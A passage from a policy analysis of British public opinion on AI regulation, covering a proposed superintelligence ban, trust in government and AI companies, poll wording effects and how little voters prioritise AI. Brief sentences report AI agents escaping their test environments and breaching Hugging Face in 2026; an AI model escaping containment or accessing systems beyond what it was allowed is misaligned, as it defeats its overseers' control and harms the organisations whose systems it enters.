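On the day Sobel introduced the bill, the government said a ban was not the "right approach", although it was exploring narrower measures against national security risks (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). More than 70 MPs and peers then wrote to Andy Burnham to ask him to change his mind. They included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The bill's second reading, its first full debate, was due on 13 November.

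"Not the right approach" hardly explains the government's objection, but ministers had said a little more in the House of Lords in February. Lord Leong, a government whip, acknowledged that some experts expected AI to exceed human capabilities by 2030, with significant effects on the economy and national security, according to Hansard (2026). In the same exchange, the government promised to legislate where necessary but "without stifling innovation", according to Westminster Brief (2026). The government seems to object because a law could stifle innovation, rather than because it dismisses superintelligence as science fiction.

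That is hard to reconcile with the AI minister's argument that Britain effectively has a ban already, because it lacks the data centres to train such a system. If nobody could build superintelligence in Britain, a ban on building it would do little harm. Ministers have better reason to worry about the restrictions on precursors, which could affect work that companies do in Britain now.

### Would a ban in one country work?

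Critics of a national ban say that superintelligence built in California or Shenzhen would be just as dangerous to Britain. When the January 2025 poll came out, the technology site BGR called the idea "a futile endeavor" for this reason, though it saw nothing wrong with requiring proof of safety. The bill could not prevent such a project, because it creates no offence for work done wholly abroad. But researchers in London could be committing an offence if they did a substantial part of the technical work on a model that their employer trained in America, though the company could avoid this by moving them abroad.

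Sobel replies that a national ban is a step towards a treaty. In *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, published in The House, he concedes that the bill may not deliver an international agreement on its own, but argues that Britain is well placed to lead because it hosted the Bletchley Park summit, created AISI and will chair the G20 in 2027. In January, a peer had also called for Britain to prevent development on its own soil and champion a worldwide ban (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Woolley's petition on Parliament's website, *Seek a global ban on superintelligence*, asks only for an international agreement.

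The bill would require the home secretary to seek a treaty and to convene ministerial meetings on it at least twice a year. The treaty should provide for inspections and for measures to induce other countries to join. A country that has already given something up can more credibly ask others to do the same, but Britain would give up very little, since most frontier training happens in other countries. The governments it most needs to persuade are those of the United States and China. Cappelletti reports that the Sanders bill is unlikely to pass Congress and that President Trump has resisted calls for more oversight. Burnham plans to use the G20 presidency to seek an agreement on AI safety, but a ban was not among the four guardrails he proposed in November.

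The British public may find the objection about other countries more persuasive than ControlAI's results suggest. Public First asked people to choose between staying at the technological frontier and developing AI responsibly, even if that meant slower progress and a lead for countries such as China. People preferred responsible development by only 43% to 39%. The question was not about superintelligence, and someone who wanted Britain to keep up in AI generally could still want every country to stop short of superintelligence. Unlike a ban in Britain alone, a treaty that bound China would also remove the need to choose.

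## Does the public think the government can oversee AI companies?

Most people seem to doubt that the government can oversee AI companies. In a YouGov poll in October 2023, about 13% of adults were confident that British governments could regulate AI effectively, and 73% had little or no confidence. Yet in a ControlAI poll that month, 70% said the government should have the power to prohibit the release of AI models.

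"Confidence in the government" can mean at least three things. People might believe that officials have the expertise to examine a frontier model and understand what they find. They might believe that the government can regulate effectively, which also takes legal powers, money and some leverage over foreign companies. Or they might trust ministers to act in the public interest even when the industry wants something else. A person could admire AISI's testers but expect ministers to ignore their warnings for fear of losing an investment, or trust ministers' intentions but think that no British official can keep up with OpenAI's engineers.

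### Effective regulation

The most direct evidence is YouGov's *How much confidence do you have, if any* (2023), which asked 2,805 adults in Great Britain on 26 October 2023 how much confidence they had that "current and future UK governments" could regulate AI effectively. The five results were 2%, 11%, 43%, 30% and 14%.

YouGov usually lists such answers from most to least confident, with "don't know" last. If it did so here, 2% had a lot of confidence, 11% a fair amount, 43% not very much and 30% none at all, while 14% did not know. The reverse order is hard to believe because it would mean 73% of the public were confident, whereas Diffusion found two years later that most people distrusted the government to control AI.

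Because the question covers "current and future" governments, the result is hard to blame on one party. Respondents also had to judge governments that nobody has elected yet, so some answers probably reflect general pessimism about the British state. Others may reflect the limits of any national law, since a respondent could think highly of British officials and still doubt that they could do much about companies in California.

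YouGov does not seem to have repeated the question, so the 13% figure dates from just before AISI existed. Nobody knows whether the institute's work, the change of government or the AI incidents of 2026 have changed it.

The accountancy and consulting firm EY (2026) found much more trust when it asked a different question, with 41% of UK respondents trusting governments to manage AI-related data effectively. The two results are compatible, because managing data is a more familiar task than overseeing a frontier developer. EY also found that scepticism was often highest among the people who used AI most, particularly educated white-collar workers. This suggests that lack of knowledge about AI is not the only reason people distrust institutions to deal with it.

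### Expertise

No British poll on AI law appears to have asked directly whether the government has the expertise to oversee frontier developers. Two related results concern government as a user of AI, which is a separate matter because a council could mishandle a welfare algorithm while a specialist agency tested frontier models well. TechRound reports that 40% of respondents trusted the public sector to use AI responsibly in a survey of more than 2,000 UK adults by the polling company Opinium for Nesta, an innovation charity. English and colleagues found that more Britons thought AI had harmed the running of local and national government than thought it had helped, by a margin of 20 points.

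The Nesta survey also found that 52% wanted the public to be involved before AI enters public services, and only 20% wanted to leave such decisions to technical specialists. So people might be dissatisfied if government specialists made the decisions alone, even if the specialists were excellent. But respondents were thinking about schools and hospitals, where parents and patients have relevant experience. They might defer more to specialists on whether a model can help someone build a weapon.

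A good question about expertise should specify whose expertise it means. More than half of Diffusion's respondents had no opinion of AISI, so many people asked about "the government" would picture ministers and generalist civil servants rather than AISI's technical specialists. Describing AISI first might raise confidence in the government's expertise, though mentioning how small its budget is compared with the industry's spending might lower it again.

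### Motives

There is more evidence about whether people think the government would act in their interest. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's poll of late 2025, 59% did not trust the government, according to Mr Branding's *Only 44% Of UK Public Trust Tech Companies* (2025), a blog's copy of the institute's press release. Whoever republished the release added the paragraph containing this figure, so it is second-hand. But the 51% it gives for distrust of large technology companies matches Parker's account of the poll, so the 59% probably comes from the poll too.

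It is less clear that the 59% were thinking about AI. The paragraph describes trust in companies "to act in the public's interest" and then adds the government without naming a topic. People who distrusted the government over taxes or immigration may well have given the same answer.

The poll also found that 84% were concerned about the government putting the technology sector's needs ahead of the public's when regulating AI. At least 25% of respondents (84 − 59) therefore had this concern without saying that they distrusted the government. Being concerned that something might happen is weaker than expecting it, and naming a specific danger in a question tends to increase concern about it. The 84% is good evidence that people see a conflict of interest, but it does not show that 84% think the industry controls ministers.

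In the 2024 survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute, 50% of respondents said that decisions about AI did not represent their views and values, while 27% said they did. People aged 65 to 74 were more likely to feel unrepresented (57%) than those aged 18 to 24 (40%). Older people were also the keenest on making a regulator responsible for safe AI, so feeling unrepresented does not seem to put people off public oversight.

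### Supporting powers while doubting the government

Many people support state powers over AI even though they do not trust the government. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's poll of late 2025, 89% supported giving the government or regulators the power to halt the use of harmful AI tools, and 59% of the same respondents did not trust the government. At least 48% must therefore have held both views (89 + 59 − 100).

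The two YouGov polls from October 2023, taken about a week apart with different respondents, suggest the same thing. If the two samples held the same opinions, people who were confident in government regulation accounted for at most 13 of the 70 percentage points of support for blocking releases. At least 57 points, or about four-fifths of the support, came from people who had little or no confidence or did not know.

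One possible reason is that people trust the companies even less. ControlAI reported in 2023 that only 12% trusted technology chief executives to make decisions about AI in the public interest. Its summary describes this group as having "much or little trust" and the opposite group as having "little to no trust", so "little" appears in both. The 12% presumably chose the top two answers on a four-point scale. Distrust was similar among Conservative (78%), Labour (81%) and Liberal Democrat (83%) voters.

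In ControlAI's 2025 poll, 9% of respondents trusted chief executives. If both polls used the same wording and the first had about 2,000 respondents, a three-point fall would be slightly larger than chance usually produces, before allowing for weighting. It would still be a small change in an already very low figure.

Other surveys show much less hostility. Mr Branding reports that 44% trusted large technology companies, more than three times the share who trusted chief executives in ControlAI's first poll. People may think of the phone or search engine they use every day when asked about companies, and of a particular billionaire when asked about chief executives. ControlAI also asked specifically about decisions on AI.

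These are the closest available comparisons between government and companies:

| What people judged | Government | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in governments to regulate AI effectively (YouGov, 2023), against trust in chief executives to decide in the public interest (ControlAI, 2023) | 13% | 12% |
| Trust to manage AI-related data effectively (EY, 2026) | 41% | 43% |
| Distrust (Mr Branding, late 2025) | 59% | 51% for large technology companies, 69% for social media companies |
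| Concern about their building AI to assess welfare claims (Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute, 2022) | 51% | 66% |
| Concern about their building AI to predict cancer risk from scans (Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute, 2022) | 44% | 61% |

The first row compares a judgement of ability with a judgement of motives, so the near-tie means little. The other rows judge the government and companies on the same measure, and the results are mixed. Companies did clearly worse than the government when people considered who should build a sensitive system, about the same on managing data, and better on general trust, except for social media companies. Brookings' *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance*, a review of American and British research, concludes that people trust neither governments nor companies to implement regulation effectively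 on their own.

Opinion of AI companies may have worsened since these surveys. In September 2026, after the summer's incidents, YouGov asked how much confidence people had in AI companies to control their models and prevent them from being used to hack confidential data (*How much confidence, if any, do you have in artificial intelligence (AI)*, 2026). Hale (2026) reported that three in five Britons were not fans of the AI giants (*New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*). YouGov also found that tobacco and gambling firms were far more unpopular (*How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?*).

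Greater distrust of companies therefore explains at most part of the preference for government powers, and it may not be necessary. A person can distrust a builder and a building inspector equally and still prefer a house that the inspector has checked, because the two have different reasons to cut corners. When Diffusion made people choose, 78% preferred government powers to trusting the companies. General trust ratings would not have predicted this, since the government sometimes scores lower on them than the companies do.

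### An independent body instead of ministers

Some people may want the state to have these powers but not want ministers to use them. In the 2022 survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute, respondents could choose up to two bodies that should be most responsible for keeping AI safe, and "The Government" and "An independent regulator" were separate options. The regulator came first with 41%, and no other option got more than 26%. People who felt well informed about new technologies chose much the same bodies as everyone else.

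People were also less concerned about universities building AI for welfare assessments (42%) than about companies or another government department doing so. They seem to prefer organisations that don't sell the technology and aren't run by politicians, which is a reason to be wary of an institute inside a ministry, such as AISI.

This can explain much of the Ada Lovelace Institute's 89%, because its question offered "government or regulators" and respondents could have had only regulators in mind. It explains less of ControlAI's 70% and Diffusion's 78%, since both questions named the government. Some respondents may have counted regulators as part of the government when they approved of the powers, then thought of ministers when YouGov asked about confidence, but this ambiguity probably doesn't explain the whole gap between approval and confidence.

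Independence could reassure people who think ministers are too close to technology companies, but it would not address the other doubts. A new regulator would still have to recruit scarce specialists, and it would have no more authority than a minister over a data centre in Texas.

### What people want and what they expect

Another difference is that ControlAI asked what the government *should* be able to do, while YouGov asked how well people expected governments to do it. People can consistently want the government to have a power and doubt that it will use it well, just as many want the police to investigate burglaries but doubt that they will catch the burglar. This fits every result here, including those from questions that mentioned the government.

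Some of the questions about regulation were worded as if it would work. In the survey by English and colleagues, for example, 78% of Britons chose "effective regulations", which people could choose even if they expected real regulations to fail.

People may also have doubted the government partly because it lacked powers. In October 2023 no minister could make a developer hand over a model or delay a release, so "not very much confidence" was a reasonable answer whatever someone thought of the government's competence. People who reasoned this way would want new powers because the government lacked them, and might become more confident once Parliament had granted those powers. YouGov's mention of future governments weakens this reading a little, since a future government could have acquired the powers.

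The best of these explanations is that support reflects what people want and confidence reflects what they expect, but it is also the hardest to test because it would fit almost any combination of high support and low confidence. A pollster could ask people who support a blocking power how likely the government would be to use it well, then ask those who answer "unlikely" whether they still want it. If most said yes, their support would not depend on confidence in the government. If many changed their minds, the usual yes-or-no question would overstate support for the power as a British government would actually use it.

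## How firm are these opinions?

Most Britons would probably still support testing AI and enforcing rules on it if the questions were worded differently or warned of slower innovation. The 60% support for banning smarter-than-human AI is less secure. There has been little political argument against either position, and respondents in these polls did not hear Jonathan Reynolds's argument, made in December 2026, that a British testing law would achieve little and might lose the country access to the technology. Very few Britons name AI among the country's most important issues, so many may have given it little thought before a pollster asked.

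### Wording

Some people agree with whatever a pollster proposes, out of politeness or to save effort, and this can overturn a majority. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser describe an American experiment in *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981). They asked one random group whether they agreed that individuals were more to blame than social conditions for crime, and about 60% did. They gave a second group the opposite statement, and about 57% agreed with that too. When a third group had to choose between the two, only 46% blamed individuals, so the agree-or-disagree format had added about 14 points.

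ControlAI's 2025 question on outlawing smarter-than-human AI presented a single proposal, as Perrigo describes it. If that format also added 14 points, true support for a ban would be 46%, no longer a majority but possibly still more than opposed it. Subtracting 14 points from the 87% who wanted developers to prove safety leaves 73%. These are pessimistic estimates, because the effect varies by topic and a specific law probably attracts less automatic agreement than a general statement about blame.

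An introduction that gives only one side's reasons can also raise support. In a British experiment that Stone reports from the December 2025 survey, text about the country's dependence on American technology raised support for developing AI in Britain by 10 points, while text about competition from China raised it by only two. Adding a single word can also change responses. Net favourability was −24 for "AI technology companies" and −33 for "US AI technology companies".

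ControlAI's question about making AISI a regulator probably needed to introduce the institute, because so few people know it. An introduction saying that AISI depends on the companies' goodwill would be accurate, but it would leave out the argument that goodwill helps AISI learn more. If such an introduction had as much effect as the text about American technology, support without it would be 64%, not 74%.

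Earlier questions can also influence later answers. In 1948 Herbert Hyman and Paul Sheatsley asked Americans whether the United States should admit communist reporters, and 36% said yes. When interviewers first asked whether the Soviet Union should admit American reporters, the figure was 73%. People who had just supported access for American reporters were reluctant to deny it to communist ones.

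In the same way, someone who had just told YouGov that the law should prohibit AI that can escape its environment might find it awkward to oppose a ban on smarter-than-human AI. The question order could also have lowered support for the ban, if people first approved compulsory testing and then felt a ban went too far. YouGov's full tables would show which question came first.

ControlAI can fairly reply that surveys it had no part in support the same conclusion. YouGov's international study, the Ada Lovelace and Alan Turing survey and King's College London all found majorities in favour of regulation. YouGov's own question on superintelligence, from December 2023, produced a similar figure, with 60% uncomfortable with the idea of AI more intelligent than the average human and 26% comfortable. Being uncomfortable with such AI is a much weaker position than wanting to outlaw it, but the campaign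 evidently did not create the unease.

Diffusion's survey also avoids the problem of automatic agreement by asking respondents to choose between two statements, and this question produced some of the largest majorities. The wording still favoured regulation. Respondents who did not want "strong laws" had to say that "we should trust companies to innovate responsibly", which a public that distrusts those companies is unlikely to do. Respondents could not choose either of the positions that ministers have taken: keeping AISI's testing voluntary, or distrusting the companies but doubting that a British law would work.

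### What people would give up

Support for a law may fall once people learn what it would cost. Several surveys have set protection against something that respondents might value:

| What people might give up | Survey | Chose protection | Chose the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster AI development | English and colleagues, 2025 | 78% | 8% |
| Innovation without bureaucratic delay | Stone, 2025 | 78% | 10% |
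| Competitiveness, by restricting the use of copyrighted work | Stone, 2025 | 70% | about 17% |
| The most advanced tools, by relying less on American AI | Stone, 2025 | about 69% | about 16% |
| Children's preparation for a digital world | Stone, 2025 | 67% | about 23% |
| Faster innovation, with a risk of unintended harm | King's College London, 2026 | 66% | 13% |
| Simpler public services, through digital ID | Stone, 2025 | 51% | 35% |
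| New treatments, through sharing NHS data | Stone, 2025 | about 48% | about 41% |
| A place at the technological frontier, with a lead for countries such as China | Dupont and colleagues, 2024 | 43% | 39% |

Stone's survey included six of these trade-offs. People preferred protection by roughly three to one or more on four of them, but were much more divided on digital ID and NHS data, where the alternative was a benefit they could easily picture, such as a new treatment. In the question about powers over AI companies, the alternative was only that innovation would not be "slowed down by bureaucracy", a benefit few people would miss. Opponents of a testing law might therefore do much better if they could name a medicine it would delay.

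Digital ID differs in another way, because the protective answer limited the government's power. People who want protection from AI companies may also want protection from officials, and an opponent could describe a frontier AI law as a threat from officials.

The Public First survey by Dupont and colleagues also found that 56% wanted policymakers to move cautiously before making new laws on AI. The wording favoured opponents of new laws, much as YouGov's "effective regulations" favoured supporters, since hardly anyone wants Parliament to legislate carelessly. Someone could ask for caution and still want a well-drafted testing law.

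### Sponsor, date or wording?

The share choosing protection was 35 points higher in Diffusion's question about powers over AI companies than in Public First's question about China. Opinion may have moved in the roughly 18 months between the two polls. Researchers have repeated only one question, on whether laws would make people more comfortable with AI, and the share saying yes rose by 10 points in two years. At that rate, a change in opinion would explain about 8 of the 35 points.

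The two surveys' sponsors also had different aims, but a sponsor that wants faster adoption of AI does not always find a public opposed to regulation. The subtitle of *What the UK Thinks About AI* (Gilbert and Zandermann, 2025) shows the Tony Blair Institute's aim, which is to build trust "to accelerate adoption". Yet according to Stone, the institute's survey with Ipsos found that most people thought the government, rather than companies, should be mainly responsible for making AI safe.

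Support for safety seems to depend most on what the question weighs it against. All the questions in Stone's survey had the same sponsor and date, yet the share giving the protective answer ranged from 78% down to about 48%. That 30-point range is nearly as large as the gap between the two surveys. Some of it reflects real differences between the subjects asked about, such as medical records and frontier models. Sponsors probably influence results most by choosing which drawback respondents hear about.

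King's College London's survey also shows how much interpretations can vary. In *70% of UK Public Concerned About the Economic Impact of AI*, Greenberg quotes the university's Elena Simperl as saying that the public "isn't asking us to slow down on AI". Yet 66% in that survey chose close regulation even if it slowed innovation. Both can be right if people would accept slower innovation to get close regulation but don't want the slowdown for its own sake.

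A more specific measure drew less support and divided voters by party. In YouGov's *How do Britons think AI will impact the UK*, 47% supported a tax on work done by AI and 20% opposed it. Support was 55–58% among people who voted Labour, Liberal Democrat or Green at the last election, while Reform UK voters split almost evenly, by 34% to 31%. A frontier AI bill could divide people in the same way if a party campaigned against it, although the bill would not introduce a new tax.

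### How people respond to campaign messages

Diffusion also played its respondents five recorded messages about AI policy. They turned a dial while listening to show how persuasive they found each moment, from 0 to 100, with 50 as neutral. They gave a considered score afterwards. Stone reports these averages:

| Message | Dial score after 10 seconds | Considered score |
|---|---|---|
| Require consent and payment for creators' work | 61.8 | 75.4 |
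| Give an independent AISI powers to test, audit and switch off unsafe systems | 61.4 | 72.7 |
| Give workers and unions a say | 61.9 | 72.2 |
| Keep AI under human control and build safeguards now | 53.9 | 70.4 |
| Take an agile, pro-innovation approach with clear, risk-based rules | 62.5 | 67.1 |

Scores for the message about AISI rose most during the proposal itself. Over about 12 seconds, they rose by 11 to 18 points in each of Diffusion's six attitude groups, and the groups ended within three points of each other. This suggests that people liked the powers themselves, not only the patriotic or reassuring language around them.

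The innovation message had the highest score at first and the lowest after people had thought about it. Its score fell from 64 to 61 among the most worried group but rose from 65 to 75 among the most optimistic. A minister's speech about responsible innovation might therefore be well received at first but persuade fewer people later.

Diffusion says that the public "has already made up its mind on AI", but these tests are weak evidence for that. None of the five messages opposed regulation, and even the innovation message promised rules. All five also scored well above neutral, so the same public found both a powerful regulator and an agile approach persuasive. A persuasiveness score does not show whether anybody changed their mind. To find out, Diffusion would have had to play Reynolds's argument to some respondents and then ask them again whether they wanted the law.

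The safeguards message is the closest to ControlAI's own case, and it was slow to win people over. Its dial score at the end of the recording was 66.1, the lowest of the five messages. In one of Diffusion's focus groups, a participant called the idea of losing control of AI "scaremongering", and another said "you can just turn it off". ControlAI can respond with examples such as the agents that got out of their test environments in July 2026, but poll questions about a ban do not usually include this objection.

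### What people know

In the 2025/26 public survey by DSIT, the government's science department, 97% of respondents said they were at least aware of AI, and 56% had used the kind that answers questions in writing. We can infer little from this about how many people know what a training run is. Yet in ControlAI's 2023 poll, about four in five people gave an opinion on registering training runs.

A low "don't know" share is poor evidence that people understand a term, because people give opinions on things they have never heard of. When George Bishop and colleagues asked residents of Cincinnati about the fictitious "1975 Public Affairs Act", about a third took a side. Patrick Sturgis and Patten Smith repeated the exercise in Britain with other invented measures, in *Fictitious Issues Revisited* (2010). A significant minority offered a view, and people who said they were interested in politics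 were more likely to do so.

Guessing cannot explain all of ControlAI's result, though. If only 20% of the public knew what a training run was, and a third of the rest guessed, about 53% would have answered "don't know", nearly three times the actual 18%. People probably understood enough from the rest of the question, which was about companies having to tell the government what they were building. Their answers reflect a real opinion about oversight, but reveal little about whether they prefer registration to licensing, or how large they think a training run should be before the rule applies.

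Knowing more about AI does not seem to turn people against regulating it. Diffusion scored people out of 100 on nine questions about how AI works and its risks. Stone reports that 51% of the group he calls Pragmatic Sceptics scored 60 or more, compared with 27% of Alarmed Populists. Almost everyone in both groups supported stronger laws, though the groups were defined partly by how worried people were about AI.

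Knowledge may make more difference to which law people want. In the focus groups, a retired woman said the government should "bring in experts and give them the power to act for us". A senior software engineer objected to the word "audit" and instead wanted specific compulsory tests, public reports of incidents, and withdrawal of a system after verified harm. A poll would count both as supporters of regulation. But the engineer's version would not let a regulator block a model before it had hurt anybody, which is the power the Commons business committee found missing.

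Focus groups are a limited guide to what people would think after hearing both sides. In a deliberative study, a cross-section of the public questions experts who disagree, discusses the evidence over several days and reaches a view. The nearest British example on AI is probably the People's Panel, which the campaign group Connected by Data organised around the Bletchley Park summit in 2023. Eleven people followed a programme of public events on AI, and their recommendations included a global body to govern it. That is consistent with the 78% support for a global watchdog in ControlAI's poll, but eleven people are far too few to estimate how the country would vote after the same experience.

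### How much people care

Britons worry about AI without treating it as a priority. YouGov found that 75% were concerned that it could eventually threaten humanity, though only 29% were very concerned. Every month, Ipsos asks people to name, in their own words, the most important issues facing the country. In Ipsos' *Issues Index January 2026* (2026), 2% mentioned AI or technology, the same share as mentioned council tax and local government. Immigration came first with 41%, followed by the economy with 34%.

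A few more people chose the subject when they were shown a list of options. Later that month, a YouGov (2026) poll for the communications firm iNHouse let 2,121 adults pick up to three issues, and 5% picked technology and AI. That was slightly more than picked pensions and far fewer than the 54% who picked the cost of living.

AI did not become a leading concern after OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face in July. In Ipsos' *Issues Index August 2026* (2026), based on interviews from 5 to 11 August, only 5 of 995 people named AI or technology as the most important issue. By November, inflation and immigration were tied at the top, according to Ipsos' *Inflation concern rises to join immigration as the biggest issue facing Britain* (2026).

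Few people have signed petitions on the subject. D'Sa (2025), in *Establish the AI Security Institute as a statutory body*, asked Parliament to let AISI evaluate models before release and block any that posed a threat. Large majorities support both powers in polls, but the petition closed on 8 November 2025 with 39 signatures after six months, short of the 10,000 needed for a government response. UK Parliament's *Hold an urgent Citizens’ Assembly on AI and enact its recommendations* closed with 85 signatures, and Woolley's call for a global ban on superintelligence had 63 in June 2026, when it was still open.

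The totals show that no organised body of supporters was looking for something to sign, but they do not measure how many people agreed with these petitions, because few can have known they existed. Yet by Stone's figures, 57% of Alarmed Populists and 53% of Pragmatic Sceptics had signed a petition on some subject in the past year. Together, these signers make up about a fifth of all adults.

Diffusion claims that anxiety about AI "is reshaping the electoral map". Its main evidence is that people who have left Labour since 2024 are markedly more worried about AI than those who have stayed. Diffusion accepts that this anxiety is "not the sole driver", but a single survey cannot show that it is a driver at all. Someone who thinks the country is going badly may well leave the governing party and also expect the worst from a new technology. Women were also more worried about AI than men and left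 Labour in greater numbers, so anything else that drove women away would produce some of the link between worrying about AI and leaving Labour.

The issue rankings put a rough limit on how much of Labour's lost support technology and AI could directly explain. Labour's share of Diffusion's sample fell 19 points, from 33% in 2024 to 14%. If all of the 5% who picked technology and AI in YouGov's poll had left Labour for that reason, they would account for about a quarter of the loss. Using Ipsos's 2%, the share would be about a tenth. The true figures must be far lower, because many of those people never voted Labour or still do.

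Diffusion also found AI in the low single digits in its own survey. Stone replies that AI affects votes through issues people do name, such as jobs and the cost of living, and 74% of his respondents expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. That is plausible, but a voter worried about losing work to a chatbot may want retraining or a tax on automation, and would have little reason to choose a party for its policy on testing frontier models.

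Ministers have little reason to fear either delaying or passing a bill on an issue that ranks this low. But rankings can change quickly. Coronavirus went from almost unknown to the top of the Ipsos index within a few months in 2020, and in August 2026 nobody named it as the country's most important issue. A serious AI accident in Britain could raise AI up the rankings in a similar way, and people would then form their views from the accident and the arguments that followed.
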